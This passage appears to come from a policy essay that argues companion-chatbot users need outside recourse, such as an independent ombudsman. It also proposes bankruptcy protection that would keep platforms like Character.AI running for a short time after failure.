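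Users need to be able to seek recourse from somebody outside the company. The Nomi user's experience suggests that a better complaints form would achieve little. An independent ombudsman, like Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, could order the company to correct a fault or pay a refund.

A bankrupt company may be unable to meet such duties. British package-holiday firms have to arrange financial protection so that their customers can get home if the firm fails, and companion platforms could arrange similar protection to keep their chatbots running temporarily. Two months of computing would cost Character.AI roughly $12 million, judging by its reported income, losses and share of spending on computing, and would give users time to save their conversations and say goodbye.
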